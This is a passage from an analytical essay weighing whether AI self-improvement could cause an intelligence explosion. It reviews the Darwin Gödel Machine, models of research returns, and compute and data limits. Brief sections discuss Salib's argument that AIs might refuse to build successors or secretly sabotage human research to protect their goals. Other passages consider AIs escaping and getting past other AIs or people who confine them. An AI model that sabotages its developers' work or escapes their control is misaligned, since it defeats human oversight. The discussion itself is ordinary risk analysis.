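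To modify itself through training, an AI would need many chips and would do the same kind of work an AI lab does every day. Much of that work is fairly routine. Patel and a Princeton student compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. An AI could do this kind of work without understanding its own weights.

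The line between learning and self-modification is hard to draw. Ben Goertzel complained in 2010 that nearly all learning involves some self-modification. In a later LessWrong discussion, someone suggested that a program modifies itself only if it changes its rules. A calculator stores new numbers and a game of Tetris draws new blocks, but their rules stay the same. This distinction works for calculators but not for a general-purpose computer, which can run any new program without changing the rules of its own circuits. Yampolskiy argued that most of the original code would be gone after a few rounds of recursive improvement, so it is unclear what the "self" is. The argument doesn't depend on how these questions are settled, because step 1 also includes an AI that builds a successor.

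### Proving that a change helps

The most rigorous design for a self-improving program is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s. One part of the machine works on its assigned task, while another searches for mathematical proofs that a particular change to the machine's code would improve it. The machine makes a change only when it finds such a proof. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

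If the machine's assumptions about itself and the world are correct, it can never make itself worse, but nobody can run it usefully. Yampolskiy describes the general approach as searching every possible program up to some length for one that is provably an improvement. At 8 bits per character, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible programs of only 125 characters, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

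AI has since become very good at finding proofs, but the bigger obstacle to a practical Gödel machine is writing down what to prove. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent (an AI that can read, write and run code) that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool may help, or it may confuse the agent because it suits a different setup. Which of these happens depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the tasks it will face, and nobody knows how to state that as a theorem.

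### Testing instead

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with experiment. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, begins with a single coding agent built on a language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a "parent" from an archive of all the working agents so far. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
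2. The parent looks through the records of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes one improvement to itself.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive, and the more promising agents go on to larger tests.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' improvements were ones a human engineer might think of, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a problem and having another model pick the best.

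Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-improvement mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, however good its offspring became. That version improved early on, but its gains soon tapered off. This is the most relevant result for step 1, because it suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. Another version kept no archive, so each agent could build only on the latest one. It also did worse, because one bad change could spoil everything that followed. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

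The agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen. This was about twice the original agent's score, and is evidence that the agent hadn't just adapted to SWE-bench. It also did well with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original agent solved 19% of a SWE-bench sample and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

However, the system's language model never changed, so all the gains came from the software around it. The agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees, and the resulting agent still fell short of the best commercial systems of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training program and so update the model, but they left this out because of its cost and complexity.

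They also assumed that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a later system that drops this assumption and rates each agent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose one agent solves 40% of the tasks but its descendants solve 30%, while another solves 35% and its descendants solve 50%. The system would favor the second agent's line. The system outperformed earlier methods on SWE-bench and Polyglot and took less time. Its best agent also beat a leading human-designed one when both used the same model.

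These systems show that an AI well below human level can make useful changes to its own software, and that the changes can build on one another. But they aren't evidence that an AI can train a better model without help, which the leading labs would need for an intelligence explosion.

### Whether it would be able to

Goertzel thought that the first human-level AIs wouldn't massively increase their own intelligence because "they won't be smart enough to do that!" He had in mind an early AI at about the level of a toddler. He found the opposite view odd and said he had met it only among people associated with Yudkowsky's institute.

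Some LessWrong readers answered that he was generalizing from humans. They argued that an AI could resemble a toddler in some ways and still be far better than any adult at other things, such as reading code. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly supports them, because the model it used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved its own tools despite being much less capable than a good AI researcher.

But Goertzel was talking about massive gains, and his case is stronger there. Very few people can advance the state of the art in AI, so an AI with the abilities of an average adult probably couldn't either. Such an AI wouldn't yet satisfy step 1, though, because that step requires the ability to do AI research. Goertzel's objection therefore mostly affects when step 1 is reached. It also bears on step 2, since an AI that can do the work of one good researcher may be a long way from transforming itself.

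Another commenter that year estimated that people would build more than 99% of human-level AIs in ways that made significant self-improvement unlikely. The commenter agreed that an AI could change its code more easily than people can change their neurons, but didn't think access to the code was the main problem. If people could rewire their own brains, the commenter argued, over 99% of them would either damage themselves or get stuck stimulating their own pleasure. People are bad at optimizing complicated systems, and a human-level AI might be just as bad.

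That is a reasonable worry about a single AI making irreversible changes to itself. It is weaker when the AI can test changes on a copy it can discard, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. People also improve AI despite being bad at optimization, because they run many experiments and keep what works.

The 99% figure also depends on treating an AI's ability to improve itself as a matter of chance. Labs now deliberately use AI for AI research, so whether they succeed matters more than what proportion of all possible designs could improve themselves. Restrictions on an AI's design may not help much either. Commenters discussed an imaginary AI called Sally that runs on a fixed chip it can't change. Asked to manage a factory's resources, Sally decides the best method is to write a software version of its own algorithm and run it on the factory's network. This creates a version of Sally without the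 chip's restrictions, even though Sally hasn't modified itself.

### Whether it would have reason to refuse

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) accepts that an AI could improve itself but argues that it would usually have good reason not to. People worry that a more capable AI might have goals that conflict with theirs and the power to pursue them, and Salib thinks an AI should have the same worry about a more capable successor. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand, since his argument requires only that the AI acts as if it had goals.

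Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips. Suppose it builds a better AI and gives it a copy of its own goal, which is to maximize the number of paper clips that it makes itself. The new AI then tries to maximize its own output, so the two compete for steel and the original loses. The original could try to avoid this by giving both AIs a shared goal, so that a clip made by either one counts for both. But training often gives an AI a goal slightly different from the intended one. The original may have come to value bending wire, because that is how it earned its rewards, while the successor learns that casting metal is faster and comes to value casting. The successor would then make more paper clips, but the original would consider this a disaster because they would be cast rather than bent from wire.

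This kind of drift happens in real systems. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. Training always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the AI still gathered all the keys, though half of them were useless.

An AI would act on this reasoning only if it could recognize the danger before it could improve itself or make a successor safe. Salib thinks this is the most likely order, since most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance AI, and nobody has worked out how to guarantee a more capable AI's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while once AI is roughly human-level, at least if the decision is up to the AIs. Competition might push them to improve anyway, as it does with people, but Salib thinks AIs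 could cooperate more easily, for example by showing one another their code. They might even secretly sabotage human research to prevent a more capable rival.

Salib allows for several exceptions. People could push AI past the human level themselves, or use AIs that have no conception of their own goals and so would have nothing to protect. An AI that only made its hardware faster would run less risk, although he thinks a large change in speed alone might alter its goals.

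The exception for AIs with no goals of their own may apply to many AIs. Salib reports that GPT-4 could explain why an AI might fear a better AI, so by his evidence models recognized the danger years ago. Yet models have since taken on more of the work of building their successors. Perhaps they can explain the danger without having any goals that a better AI would threaten. An AI whose main aim is to do what its developers ask has little reason to refuse when they ask it to help build a better AI.

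Salib's argument might apply better to future AIs with stronger goals. But an AI that refused to build its successor, or sabotaged the work, would be acting against its makers to protect its own goals, and would also be more likely to try to escape. So anyone who lowers the probability of step 1 or 2 because of Salib's argument should consider raising the probability of step 4.

### Trusting a successor

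Salib's paper-clip AI has no way to check its successor's goals. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) studied a mathematical version of this problem. They considered an AI that acts only after proving that the action serves its goals. This AI is considering whether to build a successor with the same goals and the same rule.

The AI can't check each of the successor's future actions, partly because the successor should think of things that the AI can't. It needs a general argument that the successor will do only what it has proved to be good, and that whatever it proves is true, so whatever it does will be good. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent proof system of the usual kind can show that everything it proves is true. An AI that insisted on proof therefore couldn't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it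 does. It could approve one with a weaker proof system, but that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system, and so on.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this for simple cases. They left the problem open for AIs with limited computing power and for AIs that reason with probabilities, as any real AI would have to.

Testing worked for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but an AI might still have reason to seek proof. According to the post introducing the paper, some mistakes are too serious to find by trial and error. A bad change to a file editor makes a few tasks fail, but a bad change to the code that represents the AI's goals could cause a catastrophe, and the changed goals might give the AI no reason to reverse it. Small risks also add up over many changes. If each change had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of at least one corruption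 in 1,000 changes would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A valid proof has no such risk as long as its assumptions are true.

One reader doubted that the work was relevant, because there are so many ways to model a self-improving system that any one model will probably not matter. The reader said one could just as well use the Chinese economy as a model, or a chess program that adjusts its own strategy. Yudkowsky replied that work on a difficult problem has to start somewhere, and that a precise model at least shows what is missing.

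The problem stops an AI from building successors only if the AI insists on proof. People hire their replacements without proving anything about them, and labs rely on tests when they train new models. An AI could do the same. The problem therefore gives little reason to doubt that an AI will build successors, but good reason to doubt that their goals will stay the same over many generations.

### Several projects at once

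In the 2010 discussion, a commenter who disagreed with the 99% figure made a rough estimate. They gave a 75% chance that an AI's makers wouldn't explicitly forbid it to modify itself, and a 95% chance that it would make a backup first. They guessed that about half of the methods for comparing the new version with the backup would keep real improvements and reject harmful changes. Multiplying these gives about 36%, which the commenter rounded down to 35%.

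The commenter also expected people to keep building AIs until one improved itself. Suppose five projects each build a human-level AI, and each has a 35% chance of success. If the chances are independent, there is about a 12% chance (0.65⁵) that all five fail, and so about an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

Real projects aren't independent, because AI labs read the same papers, hire one another's researchers, buy similar chips and train similar kinds of models. An obstacle that stops one of them may well stop the rest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the current approach to AI can support self-improvement at all, and that if it can, each project has a 70% chance of success. A single project still has a 35% chance. But the chance that at least one of five succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.3⁵), or just under 50%, and adding more projects can't raise it above that limit. On the other hand,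 later projects can learn from earlier failures, so they may have a better chance than the first.

Multiplying a forecast for human-level AI by the commenter's 35% would be a mistake. If the forecast is for an AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher, it already includes most of the ability to build a better AI. The remaining doubts are whether its makers will let it do so and whether it will cooperate. A lab that has spent billions of dollars developing such an AI will probably put it to work.

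## Step 2: whether each improvement makes the next one easier

An AI that can build a better AI may still stop improving soon afterwards. If the new AI is 10% better at research but the next improvement is twice as hard to find, progress slows even though AIs do the research. Step 2 therefore depends on whether the AIs' research ability rises faster than the difficulty of the research.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, pointed out that making an equal is different from making something better. If people can eventually build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI could build another at the same level, but it doesn't follow that the AI or its makers could go on improving without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, Hall noted, yet they will never build even a chimp-level AI. Fifty years of attempts to write self-improving programs had also been discouraging. The programs that came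 closest, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, seemed to work well at first but then stalled. Some researchers called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

Hall still concluded that unlimited improvement is possible. He saw no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn, and he argued that anyone who can build a human-level AI can build a community of them. But he thought its members would need to be as able as research scientists, and he expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". So he predicted a slower takeoff than Vinge did.

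The part about programmers was wrong, since AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. The community may not take long to assemble either. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day. At that rate, OpenAI could match the daily work of 20 million researchers. They say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and they assume that expert-level AIs will cost about as much to run as today's. Even so, the first AI able to do a researcher's whole job would probably start work alongside millions of copies of itself.

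### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. This would guarantee that the gains don't shrink, but it doesn't cover how long each generation takes to build. If each generation took twice as long as the one before, the gains could stay the same size without producing an explosion.

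Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gets by spending its present ability on improving itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. What mattered was the number k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. Below 1, any burst of neutrons dies away. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Yudkowsky didn't offer this as evidence about AI. He used it to separate three views:

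- If k is below 1, there is a "fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance, so work w might bring a gain of only log(w). An AI that starts with 1,000 units of ability then gains 6.908 units. If it reinvests them, the gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- If k is just above 1, there is a "combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while intelligent people reinvested what they discovered, and AIs might simply join in and gradually speed it up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
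- If k is well above 1, there is an explosion. The main argument for this view is the one Yudkowsky had made in 2011, that an AI could keep improving its own mind and people can't.

Yudkowsky also cited human evolution in support of the last view, since it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is some evidence against a steep rise in difficulty around the human level, but it reveals little about the returns to AI research because natural selection and engineers search for improvements so differently.

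Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar formula, which Benthall sets out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). The rate at which intelligence improves equals *optimization power* (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by *recalcitrance* (how hard the system is to improve). Once an AI works on itself, its optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year.

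Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders of the explosion have faster growth in mind, with a percentage growth rate that keeps rising. In one of Bostrom's examples, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

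Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, so nobody can measure them to check his argument. Recent work mostly replaces intelligence with the efficiency of AI software, which people can measure at least roughly.

### The threshold

Let A stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let L stand for research effort. Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this form:

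dA/dt = Lᵃ × A¹⁻ᵇ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep improving software by the same percentage every year. The higher b is, the faster that percentage falls as software gets better.

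While people do the research, L depends on how many researchers the labs can hire. Once AIs do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A in the equation makes dA/dt proportional to A¹⁺ᵃ⁻ᵇ. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ.

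The growth rate rises as software improves if a is greater than b, and falls if a is less than b. Researchers usually write this condition as r = a/b, so the threshold is r = 1. Here r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. At r = 1, one doubling of effort produces one doubling of software efficiency, which provides just enough extra AI researchers to produce the next doubling in the same amount of time.

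Suppose a is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2¹⁻ᵇ. For r = 2, b is 0.5, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The table shows how much the doubling times depend on r.

| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
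| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |

With r = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 41 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model must fail before then. Chan and colleagues note that people must solve some problems in order, that hardware runs at a limited speed, and that r has to fall below 1 as software nears physical limits. The fifth doubling takes only three months, and large training runs can take that long or longer, so later doublings would have to come from improvements that don't require a new training run. There is also little relevant evidence for the equation, because economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year.

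Thorstad gives a good example of such a failure. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations expects population to level off at around 11 billion. But population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 before its growth slowed much. An AI that kept accelerating for ten doublings and then leveled off would be enough for the argument.

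### What the measurements of r show

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, while research staff at the leading labs grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 and 0.86, gives an estimate for r of 1.07.

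Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started much of the recent debate with *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which put r between 1 and 4. Davidson then worked with Tom Houlden on a more detailed model. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also consider how much progress would jump when AIs first take over the research and how far software is from its limits. Other estimates come from Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), who studied chess programs, and from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli compares the results:

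| Estimate | What improved | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Software in several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

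Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates are also not fully independent of each other. Eth and Davidson's estimate and the later model with Houlden both rely heavily on the same earlier study, and Eth and Davidson are both among Chan's coauthors.

There are good reasons to think the true r is lower. Labs bought far more chips during the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more computing power. Some software ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, also bring large gains only when labs train with a lot of computing power. Ideas like that would help less if the stock of chips were fixed.

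Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most of the estimates leave out everything labs do to a model after its main training, including giving it tools. The figures for research effort are also rough. Ho and Whitfill, for instance, count people who have published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighboring fields and inside companies that don't publish. They conclude that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realize and that experiments would help more than further argument.

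Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaging over three areas of AI research, they took a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now after about 17 months.

That calculation requires a to be above 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their progress. This is odd, since Chan and colleagues also list duplicated work as something that slows research. With the same r of about 1.39, the 17 months would become about 23 if a = 1 and about 44 if a = 0.5. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference between a and b determines how fast, and the published estimates provide little information about a on its own.

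### More researchers or better ones

In the simple model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates *efficiency*, how much research AIs do per unit of computing power, from *capability*, the share of research tasks they can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AIs finish their own tasks almost instantly, but research is still held up by the tasks people have to do. Improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labor, running on the same chips, over more and more tasks.

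Efficiency returns are the 1.07 in the table. For capability returns, Tadepalli started from METR's measurements of the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Assuming that research work includes long tasks in about the same proportions as METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of this progress that came from extra computing power, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

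Tadepalli then drew values for the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only span the published evidence, and the data are noisy and describe the past. The return on efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress did. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so a good measurement from inside a lab could substantially change a reasonable estimate of step 2.

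The capability figure may be too optimistic because it is based on only 96 tasks, all of which people can time. Some research work, such as deciding what is worth investigating, has no clear end point, and it may stay difficult for AI long after AI can finish a month-long programming project. The returns are so far above 1 that the figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the result, but the result would change if some essential kind of work could not be automated at all.

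### Chips for experiments

Both models leave out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Ten million AI researchers sharing one lab's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that whether limited compute would prevent an explosion depends mainly on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If it replaces them easily, an explosion is possible when returns are high enough. If it doesn't, the supply of chips limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if it would have done so with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

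Their data don't settle which is true, because the estimates run from no replacement to easy replacement depending on what counts as an adequate experiment. The ceiling is far away if researchers can learn what they need from small tests, but close if they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Labs do predict the behavior of large models from small ones, but some ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

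More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments if the experiments stay the same size. But suppose a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given size, and the lab uses the freed chips to train a model twice as big. A test at one-tenth of the new model's size then takes as many chips as a test at one-tenth of the old model's size did before, so the shortage remains.

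Even a real ceiling may leave room for a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which a parameter, ρ, measures how well labor can replace computing power. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, enough to fit ten years of progress into four months. The result is very sensitive to ρ. If labor and computing power have equal weight, the ceiling is 2 to the power of 1/0.2, or 32, at ρ = −0.2, but only 2 at ρ = −1.

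The formula also measures the ceiling relative to today's mix of people and chips. A lab with a warehouse of chips and a single slow researcher could speed up greatly by adding researchers. If labs have bought chips much faster than they could hire good people, they may be in a milder form of that position, and the ceiling would be higher than the formula gives.

An AI can also look for ways around a shortage. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a heap of uranium bricks, which won't try to push out the rod that slows its reaction. An AI short of chips would presumably choose research ideas it could check by reasoning or by small tests. This makes a complete stop unlikely, but shortages of computing power would still hold back research, and they remain the best reason to expect a weaker explosion than the simple model predicts.

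### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad thinks the claims about growth are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are in shallow water and bite easily, but the rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on labor and equipment.

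These examples show that b is above zero, which is already built into every model of the explosion. The argument depends on whether r is below 1, and Moore's law suggests that it is well above 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Because research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, the industry needed about 18 times the research effort, which is a little more than four doublings. Dividing 21 by 4 gives an r of about 5. If better chips had automatically produced proportionally more chip research, hardware progress would have accelerated sharply, even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

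An r of 5 is too high for AI software, because the research effort in that calculation includes money for equipment, which wouldn't grow by itself in a loop that improves only software. But the example still shows that research productivity can fall while progress accelerates.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is more persuasive when applied to how long the acceleration lasts. It isn't extraordinary for r to be above 1 for a while, but it would be unusual for r to stay there while software improved a thousandfold. Existing estimates of r don't settle whether it would, because each is an average over past progress and nobody has data on the ideas that are left.

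### Whether intelligence can be applied to itself

Kruel rejected claim B for a more general reason than Thorstad's. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), he compared intelligence to a searchlight that finds unknown things in the dark. A brighter light reaches farther, but the next discovery may also be farther away. For an explosion, each increase in intelligence would have to extend the light's reach by more than the distance to the next discovery grows, and he saw no reason to assume this.

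This is much the same question as whether r is above 1, but in a form that nobody could measure in 2011. Later estimates are evidence against Kruel's confidence that the distance outweighs the gains from each improvement, though they don't prove him wrong. He thought, for example, that the probability of an intelligence explosion was not above 1%, which is hard to defend when most central estimates of r exceed 1.

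Some of his supporting points now look weak. He asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter could answer that one had. He also argued that aircraft had never become generally better than birds, since an eagle can snatch prey from a mountainside and a Boeing 747 can't. That is true, but airlines don't need planes to do this. Similarly, an AI clumsy at most human tasks could still be very good at AI research.

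Kruel made a better point about luck, arguing that many great discoveries came from people who weren't looking for them, and that the noise and distractions of the human brain may help it find new things. Millions of AI researchers would have more chances to get lucky than a few thousand people. But if they are all copies of one model, they may overlook the same things. Hall similarly observed that new ideas often come from a maverick who opposes the rest of the field, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. A lab could train its AIs to differ from one another, though nobody knows how much variety it would need.

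In the comments, one reader suggested that mathematics might limit self-improvement. Laying out circuits and managing memory involve problems that computer scientists call NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. If these problems are intractable, returns to better designs might shrink fast. The same reader gave the main answer, that the cases engineers meet may be much easier than the worst ones. Another pointed out that hardware and software had already improved quickly for decades. Engineers faced the same problems throughout Moore's law and used good approximate solutions, so these problems are a weak reason to expect AIs to get stuck.

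### Data from the outside world

Benthall accepts Bostrom's formula but lets recalcitrance rise along with intelligence. If both optimization power and recalcitrance rise linearly, the rate of improvement approaches a constant. Intelligence then grows by about the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. This is the r = 0.5 row in the first table, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

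To show why recalcitrance might rise, Benthall considers prediction, which is part of almost every intelligent task. A system that predicts by the rules of probability can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. It can also get better data, but only by interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that an AI can't improve much by rewriting its own algorithms, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data.

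Accuracy and speed have limits, but knowing that they exist doesn't tell us how far an AI is from reaching them, and they may be too distant to slow its improvement. Present AI software probably has a lot of room left to improve, since many estimates find that its efficiency has kept rising by a factor of two or more a year.

Data is the most serious of Benthall's limits. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may have little to teach an AI that is better than they are. But an AI can also make data. In mathematics and programming, models now produce their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Patel's comparison of training data found gains from artificial text, which suggests that AI can make useful training data for language in general too.

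How much each improvement helps with the next depends on how quickly ideas can be tested. Checking a proof by computer takes seconds, a training experiment may take days, and testing a new drug takes years. AI research is closer to the fast end. An AI could therefore become far better than people at improving AI while its knowledge of biology or politics advanced much more slowly. Such an intelligence explosion would be uneven, but an AI far better than people at AI research and computer security would still be difficult to confine, even if it were only somewhat better at everything else.

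### Many small innovations

Hanson doubted that one team could find a decisive innovation. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong page from 2011, quotes a passage in which he compared minds to cities. Both have many parts that depend on one another in complicated ways, so, he wrote, "Minds, like cities, best improve gradually". He thought that theories which improve many abilities at once are rare, so an AI project would advance through many small improvements, most of which other people would find.

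The history of AI since then, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and the progress in training data, mostly supports his view of the improvements. But the reply on the LessWrong page is that an explosion doesn't need a single great insight. An AI that could make thousands of small improvements, copy itself and pass each improvement to every copy would still cause an explosion. The growth model doesn't require a breakthrough either.

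Hanson's other point, that the work would be spread over many teams, was stronger when only people could do research, because no company could employ more than a small share of the world's researchers. If Chan and colleagues are right that one developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, a single company could soon have more AI researchers than there are human researchers in the field in the rest of the world. It could also use its discoveries without publishing them. But several companies have chips on this scale, and they would probably automate their research at about the same time.

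So Hanson's objection gives little reason to doubt that AI progress would accelerate, but a fairly good reason to doubt that one AI would get far ahead of all the others. This matters for the later steps because an AI that tries to escape may have to get past some of the other AIs if several are equally capable, whereas one that is years ahead of every other system would only have to get past people.

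### How far it has to go

The inventor Jeff Hawkins, quoted on the same LessWrong page, argued that a computer able to design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. The page's reply is that the limits of physics leave room for an intelligence able to transform the solar system. That may be true, but the first limit that matters is how much software can improve on existing chips, and nobody knows how much that is. If software could improve only another hundredfold, improvement would stop after about seven doublings, even with a very high r.

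It is also unclear how large an efficiency gain would produce a superintelligence. With a thousandfold gain, a lab could run a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same ability, who would get much more done but might never have an idea that required greater ability. Or it could train a more able AI on the same chips. Chan and colleagues treat the two options as interchangeable in their model but call that assumption questionable. A lab would probably do some of each, and more efficient training has so far led to more capable models, which is a reason to expect that it would again.

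Over a few years, the exact value of r matters less than the attention it gets would suggest. With Chan and colleagues' first doubling of 4.5 months and a = 1, ten doublings take about 28 months at r = 1.2, 45 months at r = 1 and 65 months at r = 0.9. Progress speeds up only at r = 1.2, so only that case is strictly an intelligence explosion. But in all three cases, software improves a thousandfold in less than six years, and its makers would find the result much the same to predict and confine in difficulty. Progress could also start faster than this, because it would probably jump when millions of AI researchers took over from a few thousand people.

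This evidence supports only a rough probability for step 2, assuming that step 1 has happened. The estimates of r suggest about even odds that progress would speed up if nothing else limited it, and shortages of chips and data might lower this to 40%. If an acceleration that starts has a 60% chance of lasting until AI is far more capable than people, the probability from software alone is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. Labs will also keep adding chips, and AIs will help design better ones, so a probability between 25% and 50% within five years of step 1 seems reasonable. The probability of an explosion within two years should be lower, since that would require both a fast start and an r well above 1.

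## Measuring how far AI already speeds up AI research

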